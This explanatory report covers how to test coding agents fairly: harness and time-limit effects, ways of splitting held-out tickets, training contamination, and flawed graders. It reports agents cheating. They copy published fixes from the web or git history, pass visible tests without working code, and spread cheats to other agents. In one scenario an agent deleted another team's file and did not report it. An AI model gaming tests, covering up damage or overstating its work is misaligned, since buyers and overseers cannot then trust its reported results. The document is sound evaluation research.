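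### Time limits and supplied answers

An agent may score better with one harness than with another for reasons unrelated to what it can solve. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the same OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using OpenAI's own Codex harness and using Terminus-2, a simple harness that the benchmark uses as a common baseline. With Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower than with Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points lower. An earlier abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, gives the largest drop as 29.9 points.

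Each Terminal-Bench task has a time limit, and more than half of all failed runs reached it, so Buchanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits 32 times as long. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. Speed will matter to a customer who waits at the screen, but it may not matter to one who leaves tickets for the agent overnight. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, and its maintainers now require new runs whenever they change the resources an agent gets.

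Small incompatibilities can also lower an agent's score. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier set of repairs to the benchmark, made partly because a missing system package crashed Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. With the repairs to the test machines alone, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Some harnesses have raised scores by supplying the answers. The Terminal-Bench team reports that one company had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program file. Another company's setup uploaded the tests for each task along with the agent, which the company called an accident. A third agent began by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team removed the first two companies' submissions from the leaderboard and rescored the third agent's runs with downloaded solutions as failures.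 It now requires full logs of every successful run and uses another agent to check them.

The team counts it as cheating if a submitter "provides task-specific information to their agent". That rule is sensible for a public benchmark but too strict for a buyer who is paying for a tailored setup. The buyer should decide in advance which information the harness may contain. Testing on new tasks would expose a harness with stored solutions, because it would have none for those tasks. The tester also needs to read the logs, because an agent could still download solutions to the new tasks if they are already online.

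### Four scores at the same budget

A tester can separate most of these causes by running a plain setup and a tailored setup on both development tasks and held-out tasks. Suppose a vendor claims 85% on bug tickets. The tester draws 300 tickets at random from the claimed scope, gives a random 100 of them to the vendor and keeps the other 200 secret. If the claim covers new customers, the tester should divide whole repositories instead of single tickets, so that no repository appears in both sets. The vendor prepares the agent with the 100 tickets for as long as it likes, records the hours that its staff spend, and hands over a finished version. The tester then runs both setups once on all 300 tickets. The results might look like this:

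| | 100 development tickets | 200 held-out tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain setup | 50% | 48% |
| Tailored setup | 85% | 55% |
| Gain from tailoring | 35 points | 7 points |

The adaptation gap is 28 points. The vendor's 85% is correct for the tickets its engineers worked with, but a new customer should expect about 55%, and could get 48% without the tailoring.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty in these figures from the tickets that only one setup resolved. If the tailored setup resolved 26 held-out tickets that the plain one did not, and failed on 12 that the plain one resolved, the 7-point gain has a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points. If those counts are 38 and 3 for the development tickets, the interval for the gap between the two gains is about 16 to 40 points. A test of this size can show that most of the gain on the development tickets did not carry over to the held-out ones,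 but not whether the remaining gain is worth paying for.

The tester should look at the scores as well as the gap, because a gap of zero can have different causes. If the plain setup scored 84% on both sets and the tailored one 85%, the gap would be zero because tailoring made almost no difference, and the agent would be good at these tickets without it. If the plain setup scored 50% on both sets and the tailored one 85%, the gap would also be zero, but the vendor's work would have produced a large gain that carries over to the held-out tickets. If the tailored setup scored lower than the plain one on held-out tickets, the preparation would have made the agent worse at them.

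The choice of plain setup to compare with the tailored one can decide the result. The tester should use the same model version in its provider's standard harness, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, and add only a short prompt that any customer could write. A harness that discards the model's plans after every step would make the tailoring look far more valuable than it is.

Both setups also need the same permissions and the same limits on time and money per ticket. If the tailored setup makes five attempts and picks one, the plain setup should also get five attempts and a way to pick one. With a limit of $5 per ticket, the 600 runs cost at most $3,000, so the tester can probably afford to repeat some of them with a much longer time limit. If the difference between the setups then disappears, the tailoring mainly made the agent faster.

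To see how the agent does outside the claimed scope, the tester can also run both setups on other tasks, such as 100 feature requests. If the plain setup resolves 45% of these and the tailored one 20%, the vendor's preparation for bugs has made the agent narrower. Before the vendor concludes that agents are unreliable on feature requests, it should put as many hours into preparing the agent for them as it did for bugs, and test that version on new requests.

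Some vendors will object that they tailor the agent for every customer, so nobody would use it on an unprepared repository. In that case the product is the tailoring service, and the tester can test that service on repositories the vendor has never seen. For each repository, the tester gives the vendor a few old tickets and as many working hours as a normal contract includes, then runs the tailored agent on later tickets from the same repository. One repository would show little, but ten or twenty would give the buyer a fair idea of what the contract delivers.

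## Held-out tasks and how they leak

The comparison of plain and tailored setups works only if the held-out tickets had no influence on the agent, which is hard to guarantee. The vendor's engineers may know the code behind a ticket, and the fix may have been in the model's training data. An agent with internet access may also find the fix during the test. How well testers can prevent these leaks depends partly on which tickets they hold out.

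### Ways to split the tickets

Suppose a tester has 300 tickets from ten repositories, sets aside 100 at random and gives the vendor the rest. Almost every repository will then have tickets in both sets. As the vendor's engineers work through the 200 development tickets, they learn where each repository keeps its tax rates and how to start its tests. They write this into the agent's instructions, which also helps the agent with the held-out tickets. The held-out score is a fair estimate for new tickets from these ten repositories, but it is probably too high for tickets from other repositories.

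A random split also ignores dates. The code from when a customer opened a ticket in May already contains the fix for a ticket from March. If the May ticket is a development task and the March ticket is held out, the vendor receives the March fix in the May code. The tester can avoid this by giving the vendor only tickets from before a cutoff date and testing on later ones.

| Split | What is new in the held-out set | What the two sets still share |
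|---|---|---|
| Random tickets | The individual faults | The code, its authors and the period |
| By date | The faults and the most recent code | Most of the code and its conventions |
| By repository | The code | Often the customer and its in-house libraries |
| By customer | The company's rules, tools and staff | Often the programming language |
| By language | The language and its tools | Possibly the customer |

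A claim about new customers calls for a split by customer and by date together.

Language models can also be familiar with a repository before any vendor has prepared them for it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models by giving them the text of an issue and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asking which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file 60% to 76% of the time. On 217 recent issues from the same projects, most of them newer than the benchmark, they did so 50% to 68% of the time. On 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, no model reached 53%. New issues from familiar projects were therefore easier for the models than issues from other projects, so splitting tasks by date alone would leave much of this advantage in place.

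Splitting by repository makes the held-out average less reliable, because a tester usually has far fewer repositories than tickets. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks from some of the benchmark's repositories, while certain models resolved more than 50% from others. If the held-out set has only three repositories, its average could be high or low by luck, however many tickets they contain.

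When tasks build on each other, the tester has to hold out groups of related tasks rather than individual ones. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by giving requests to an agent. In the benchmark, the agent builds 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Replit published eight whole products and held out the other nine. If it had divided the requests at random, outside developers could have prepared using the early requests for a product and then been tested on later requests for the same product.

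### Three sources of held-out tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and divides them into three sets that share no repository. It comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can see the tasks and the results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale keeps the tasks private and publishes no results |
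| Commercial | 276 | 18 private, from startups | Scale keeps the tasks private but publishes results |

No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate as Django does in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are also larger than Verified's, with human solutions averaging 107 lines across four files.

The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But anyone can download the code, so the licences can't prevent its use. OpenAI checked several models in early 2026 and found traces of some SWE-bench Pro tasks. These were rarer and weaker than the traces of SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

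*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) relies on dates instead of licences. Its program continually turns recent GitHub issues into tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests and filtered them to 153,400 candidates. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, and the program ran the tests before and after the human fix. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which the team chose 294 for a benchmark covering 169 repositories. The team runs every model itself in the same simple harness.

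A model cannot have memorised the fix for a bug that was reported after its training ended. This protection lasts only until developers train the next model on newer data, so the benchmark needs a constant supply of new issues. Collecting them has to be automated, which makes the tasks less trustworthy. A language model labels whether each task's tests are sound, and it agreed with human annotators on only 67% of the validation examples. The collection program also accepts only issues that a project has already resolved, so the answer to every task is online by the time the task exists.

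A buyer can instead use closed tickets from its own private code. Neither the code nor the repairs are public, and the tickets resemble the work the buyer wants done. The main difficulty is getting enough tickets. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of this type, with ten tasks from codebases the firm licensed from companies. The best of eight combinations of model and harness, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The 640 scored runs work out to eight per task for each combination. Repeating the runs makes the success rate on these ten tasks more precise, but ten tasks are still a very small sample of the work companies need done.

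People can also write new tasks for existing projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes *DeepSWE*, a benchmark in which agents must add features that nobody has built yet, such as a new way of slicing lists in a small programming language. Agents can't remember or find a published solution because none exists, but features invented for a test may differ from what users request.

### Why scores fall on private code

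In Claude Code, Fable 5.1 resolves 38.8% of Real-SWE's tasks but, according to Scale Labs, 99.1% of the revised public set of SWE-bench Pro. Some of this gap could come from leaked answers, and some could come from a difference in difficulty. Real-SWE's tasks involve billing, taxes and customer migrations, often across several services with unwritten company rules, while each SWE-bench Pro task has explicit requirements added by people. The two scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

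SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial sets allow a closer comparison because Scale built both the same way. The public scores below are from Scale Labs. The commercial scores are from a copy of Scale's commercial leaderboard made in September 2026 by Morph, a company that sells access to models. All eight results used the same harness, mini-swe-agent. The intervals for the drop are approximate and based on the leaderboards' margins of error.

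| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (4 to 16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (9 to 23) |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (3 to 17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (−2 to 12) |

All four models did worse on the commercial set, but the drop for Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. The intervals are too narrow because they assume the tasks are independent, but the tasks come from only 11 repositories in one set and 18 in the other.

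Leakage may have caused these drops, but the startups' code may also be harder to work on, for example because it has less documentation. The mix of languages may differ too, and Scale Labs reports that models often do worse on JavaScript and TypeScript than on Go and Python. Harder tasks would probably lower every model's score by a similar amount, but GPT-5.4 lost three times as many points as Opus 4.6. With samples this small, chance could explain much of that difference.

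Other pairs of scores on the same leaderboards are even less comparable. GPT-5 has a public score of 41.8% and a commercial score of 14.9%, a gap of 27 points. When Scale first compared the two sets in 2025, the gap was only 8 points because the public score was 23.1%. The public score has risen since then, probably because Scale reran the model with a larger budget. Scale Labs notes that some runs had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had 250 turns and no cap. Deng and colleagues also list the 14.9% under medium reasoning, while Scale Labs lists the 41.8% under high.

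Scale's unpublished held-out set could separate some of these causes. It comes from the same kind of open-source project as the public set, but outside developers have never seen its tasks. If a model did much better on the public set than on the held-out set, its developers probably tuned it to the published tasks. A further drop from the held-out set to the commercial set would occur either because a model can memorise or look up public code, or because the startups' code is harder. Scale Labs keeps the held-out set for internal checks and does not plan to put its results on the public leaderboards.

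### Solutions in the training data

Contamination is the exposure of a model to benchmark tasks or solutions during training. A contaminated model may benefit from knowing its way around a project, which the file-naming test measured, or from remembering a particular repair. To test for remembered repairs, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human repair had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of the model's five-token sequences that also appeared in the human version. The highest share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects. A split by date therefore seems to remove most of the advantage from memorised repairs, though the models remain familiar with the project.

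The same study also gave models only the lines that came before a repair and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 12% to 32% of the Verified tasks. Some of these matches may be good guesses, since 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines, by Deng and colleagues' count. Guessing may also explain the file-naming result. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern after removing issues that mention a file path, but the right file may just be harder to guess in PyTorch than in Django. None of these tests measures how many extra tasks a model resolves because of its memory.

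OpenAI found more direct evidence that memory can raise a score. The tests for one Django task in SWE-bench Verified require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 and inferred that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

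To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the solution, a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment from Astropy's code word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. Every model tested could reproduce such details for some tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many.

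A buyer can run the file-naming test on its own tickets for a few dollars. If a model often names the right file without being shown the code, the tickets may contain too many hints, or the code may be less private than the buyer believes. The buyer can also compare results on tickets from before and after the model's training cutoff. Older tickets may be easier for other reasons, so it helps to run a second model with an earlier cutoff. If only the newer model does unusually well on tickets from between the two cutoffs, contamination is a likely cause.

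Private tickets can end up in training data too, because a test sends them to the vendor and usually to the company that runs the model. The buyer's contract with each company should forbid it from keeping the tickets or training on them.

### Looking up the fix during a test

An agent that has never seen the fix for a task can still find it during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which sells a coding agent, checked 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A second agent read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Usually the model found the accepted pull request or the fixed file on the web and copied the change almost exactly. In 9% of all runs, it searched the project's version history, which the test environment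 included by mistake and which contained the future fix.

Cursor then repeated the test with both routes closed. It removed the history before each run and blocked internet access, except to sites used to install standard software components. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

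Cursor has an interest in this result, since it gives buyers a reason to distrust public benchmarks, and Jain recommends private ones such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But a firm that wanted to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish a 21-point drop for its own model, the largest in the study. Others have found the same leak through the version history. Morph reports that a user of mini-swe-agent caught Opus 4.6 exploiting it in 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific AI model, reports a change to the test environment to close it.

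Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 of its roughly 637 successful runs (63%). Blocking lookup reduced its successes by only about 103, so it could probably have resolved around 300 of those 400 without help. Even that drop may overstate its dependence on published fixes, because the block also cut it off from manuals and discussions that any developer would read.

Cursor's numbers also depend on the prompt, because the models looked for published fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Sometimes the test environment revealed that a fix existed. In a task from 2019 about the program jq, an agent could not reproduce the bug because the test machine had a later version of jq that already included the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had solved the problem and looked for the solution.

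A fair test gives the agent everything that was available on the day the ticket arrived and nothing that came later. Developers look things up all the time, so if a ticket describes a fault in an open-source library and the maintainers had already released a repair, the agent should find it. But an agent that works on a 2019 ticket in 2026 can also look up the pull request that closed the ticket, which no developer could have done when the ticket was new. If it does, its score will overstate how well it would handle new tickets.

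Leaks are easier to prevent with private tickets, because the fix is not on the public web. The tester can leave the internet on and let the agent work as it normally would. The fix may still be in the buyer's own systems, for instance in a later branch of the code, a comment on the ticket, a team's chat or an installed copy of the finished program. Afterward, somebody should read the logs of successful runs for signs of copying. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to use AI to help with this kind of review and to share the cheating they find.

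### Repeated tests on the same hidden tasks

A secret test set can lose its value even if nobody outside the test team sees a task. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions of its agent, and each has a 60% chance of resolving any ticket. The tester runs each version once on the same 200 hidden tickets and reports only its total score. By luck, some versions will score 57% and others 64%. If the vendor advertises the highest score, it will be about 66% on average, even though that version is no better than the other 19.

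The expected score of the best version is approximately

p + m × √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true success rate, N is the number of tickets and m depends on the number of versions. It is about 1.2 for 5 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. With 200 tickets and a true rate of 60%, the winner's score is too high by about 4, 6 and 9 points respectively. Using 800 tickets would halve these errors.

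Real versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tickets, so luck affects their scores less. If 100 of the 200 tickets always succeed, 60 always fail and the other 40 succeed half the time, the best of 20 versions will score about 63% on average. But if a vendor learns which tickets failed, its engineers can work on those tickets directly, as well as pick a lucky version.

Badertdinov and colleagues warn that developers often tune harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, and that reporting only the best of several runs overstates a model's ability. Such selection can also inflate a competitor's scores. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* gives two Anthropic models the best result from three harnesses when it compares them with Cognition's own model. Morph describes a more serious case, in which a team asked Scale not to publish the team's result of 570 out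 of 731 on the public set. The team had written seven of the patches after failing the same tasks, and 371 of its results contained traces of later code or public tests.

Once a vendor uses a hidden set to pick a version of its agent, the tasks in that set count as development tasks for that vendor. Replit, for example, uses ViBench to select the models for its platform. If ViBench's nine secret products count in that decision, they are no longer held out for Replit, though they still are for other companies.

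The remedy is to choose a version on one set of tasks and test it on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their evolved harness. In the example with 20 versions, running the winner once on 200 fresh tickets would bring its expected score back to 60%. Under a related rule, Scale Labs lists a model only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. That rule cannot protect a public set, because the maker can download the tasks beforehand.

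### Building the set and replacing it

A buyer testing an agent on its own code can start by randomly dividing the repositories into three groups, one for development, one for choosing a version and one for the final test. Repositories that belong to the same customer or share most of their code should go in the same group. If the claim covers several languages, each group needs enough tickets in every language. A buyer with only a handful of repositories can divide its tickets by date instead, but the result will apply only to those repositories.

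For the final test, the buyer should use tickets that arrived after the vendor handed over the finished agent and after the model's training ended. This may mean waiting a month or two. For each ticket, an engineer restores the code as it stood on the day the ticket arrived and removes every trace of the repair. Another engineer can then spend ten minutes per ticket searching for the repair from inside the test environment. If the engineer finds it, the agent probably can too.

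Someone outside the vendor should keep the tickets and run the tests, preferably on the buyer's machines. The vendor should receive only an overall score, with no list of failures. If the vendor wants several attempts, it and the buyer should agree on the number in advance and publish it with the result. They can also divide the final tickets into sealed batches and open a new one for each attempt.

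The vendor will eventually need to see the failures to improve the agent. Once it has seen them, the tickets belong in the development set, and the buyer replaces them with newer ones. The new tickets may be easier or harder, so the buyer should keep a copy of the old agent, with its original model version, and run it on them too. If the old agent scores 55% on last year's tickets and 63% on this year's, an updated agent that scores 64% on this year's has barely improved.

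## Whether a passed test means the work was done

Fresh private tickets stop an agent from remembering or looking up the fix, but its score still depends on the tests that grade each repair. If those tests check the wrong things, they will fail some good repairs and pass some bad ones, and neither mistake will be visible in the total score.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. A task has task validity if an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to measure. A grader has outcome validity if it passes all correct work and no incorrect work. For example, a bug ticket lacks task validity if an agent can close it without finding the bug. Its grader lacks outcome validity if the tests check only part of the fault, because a partial repair will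 pass.

### How tests go wrong

Some tests are too strict. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, filed a ticket asking for its diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their code. The human-written fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name but the ticket never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails every test in the file, because the import crashes before any test can run. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove faulty ones, but this task was kept.

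Other tests check requirements that the task leaves out. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, one pull request repaired three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of these faults, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. A misleading prompt causes similar failures by steering the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

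These faults all make correct work fail, whereas tests that check too little let incorrect work pass. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips, runs each program on random numbers but never varies the data's shape or memory layout. Programs that would break on other shapes therefore pass, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

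### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of these and checked unstated requirements in 26, and the other 7 had different faults.

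The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that were audited. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of Verified's 500 tasks, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. The reviewers looked at problems a model kept failing, where they could find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept incorrect work are more likely among the tasks a model passes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of this second fault, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of Verified's tasks with incorrect patches, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

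OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and search the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers per task formed their own views before seeing the AI's analysis, and they judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had made five months earlier.

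The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure in the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. Overly strict tests are probably easier to notice than lenient ones, because somebody investigating a failed run can see the good patch that the tests rejected, whereas few people investigate the passes that lenient tests produce.

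The best score that OpenAI reports is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the working tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorised fixes. All of them are poor evidence that an agent would do well on a buyer's tickets.

### When faults change the score but not the ranking

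Buchanan and colleagues checked the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and a language model as judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions demanded too much detail, some graders checked too little, and some test environments had changed since release because they relied on outside software. After they repaired the tasks to make version 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new results, where 1 would mean an identical order.

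The faulty version would have been nearly as useful to a buyer who only wanted to know which of the 19 agents was best. But a reliability claim is about the success rate itself. If a buyer needs a success rate of at least 80%, a 12-point error can change whether they should buy.

Environments that change after release can cause even larger errors. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, uses live websites in its Chrome section. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked it, changes to those websites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks, so a leading open-source agent's score was 28 points too low. The same could happen to a buyer's test set if the tickets depend on an outside service.

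### A score for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten omitted information readers need to interpret the scores. Grading faults inflated WebArena scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 points, but on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

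τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records have not changed. But the records also stay the same if the agent does nothing. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

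Refusal tasks are still worth including, because a real airline needs an agent that can say no. The tester can require the agent to tell the customer which rule applies, and can report these tasks separately from the ones that call for action. A vendor's 70% would be much less impressive if the agent had passed all the refusal tasks and only about half of the others.

### Visible and hidden tests

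An agent that can run the tests while it works can keep editing until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such passes overstate the quality of the work. It has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Afterwards, hidden tests check the same features in combination, without requiring anything beyond the specification. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test can require all three in one query.

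Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each command in a separate piece of code, so the part that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the 35% is rough. Across all tasks, larger programs tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. The biggest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

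Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. The name is too harsh for most of what they found, because they rarely saw deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. The usual problem was parts that worked alone but not together, a mistake an honest programmer could also make. A buyer would still have received a database that passed every test but failed on ordinary queries.

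Human supervision does not remove the problem if the supervisors rely on the same tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human guidance, and the compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the gap came from programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The first suite contained only valid code, so nobody had noticed that the compiler accepted invalid code.

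Showing the agent more tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. The main models in the study, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current ones probably do better, but none of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested eliminated the gap.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found hidden tests less useful. Gabor and colleagues gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, then compared several ways of catching it. A language model that judged the agent's work caught the clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, where solutions are perhaps a hundred lines at most. Such short programs have few features that could fail to work together, so the two results are compatible. A model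 judge may be enough for small bug fixes, but for a large new feature the buyer also needs hidden tests that use its parts together.

### How often agents cheat

Agents also take shortcuts that are clearly cheating, and some models do so far more often than others. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

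| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that measured only the free space would have passed the run. To catch such damage, a grader also has to check that everything outside the task is unchanged.

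The intervals around these rates are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its ranking against Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but the gap between it and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a buyer's tickets may give an agent more or fewer opportunities to cheat.

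Instructions can also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When those agents moved to a new problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. If a product stores past repairs for its agents to reuse, one bad repair that passed the tests could therefore lead to many more.

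Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 logs from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Earlier audits had found far less cheating on such tasks, including a NIST review, cited by Kouremetis, that found it in 0.3% of logs. Buyers can't assume that a rate measured on other models or in another test environment applies to their own tests.

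### How grading errors change a measured rate

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct repairs and passes 25% of wrong ones. If t is the share of tickets that the agent really resolves, g is the share of correct repairs that the grader fails and f is the share of wrong repairs that it passes, then:

measured rate = t × (1 − g) + (1 − t) × f

On 200 tickets, three agents of different ability would get these results:

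| Correct repairs | Correct repairs that pass | Wrong repairs that pass | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (30%) | 54 | 35 | 44.5% |
| 120 (60%) | 108 | 20 | 64% |
| 180 (90%) | 162 | 5 | 83.5% |

The grader overstates the weak agent's success rate by 14.5 points and understates the strong agent's by 6.5. A weak agent produces more wrong repairs, so it has more chances for a false pass. The measured rate would be right only for an agent that actually resolves about 71% of tickets, because false passes and false failures would then cancel out. The grader also narrows the gap between the best and worst agents from 60 points to 39, but it keeps them in the right order, as happened with most agents on Terminal-Bench.

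A grader that makes mistakes can still rank agents correctly if its error rates are the same for every agent, but cheating breaks this assumption. Suppose one agent resolves 60% of tickets and the grader passes 10% of its wrong repairs. A second agent resolves only 50%, but it is better at satisfying the tests, and the grader passes 40% of its wrong repairs. If the grader also fails 10% of each agent's correct repairs, the first agent scores 58% and the second 65%, so a buyer who went by the scores would choose the worse agent.

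### Checking the grader before trusting the score

The easiest check is to grade an agent that does nothing. For bug tickets, the tester runs the grader on the original code without any patch, and every ticket should fail. A ticket that passes either has no working test for the fault or, like the airline tasks, gives credit for doing nothing. This check takes a few hours of computer time and requires no judgement.

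Next, the tester runs the grader on a solution known to be correct, starting with the original human repair. If that fails, the environment has changed or a test gives different results on different days. But the tests came with that repair, so it will nearly always pass them, as the human repair to pylint does. To find tests that are too strict, a second engineer should repair a sample of perhaps 20 tickets from their descriptions, without seeing the tests or the original fixes. If three of those repairs are sound but fail, the tests probably reject a fair amount of the agent's good work too.

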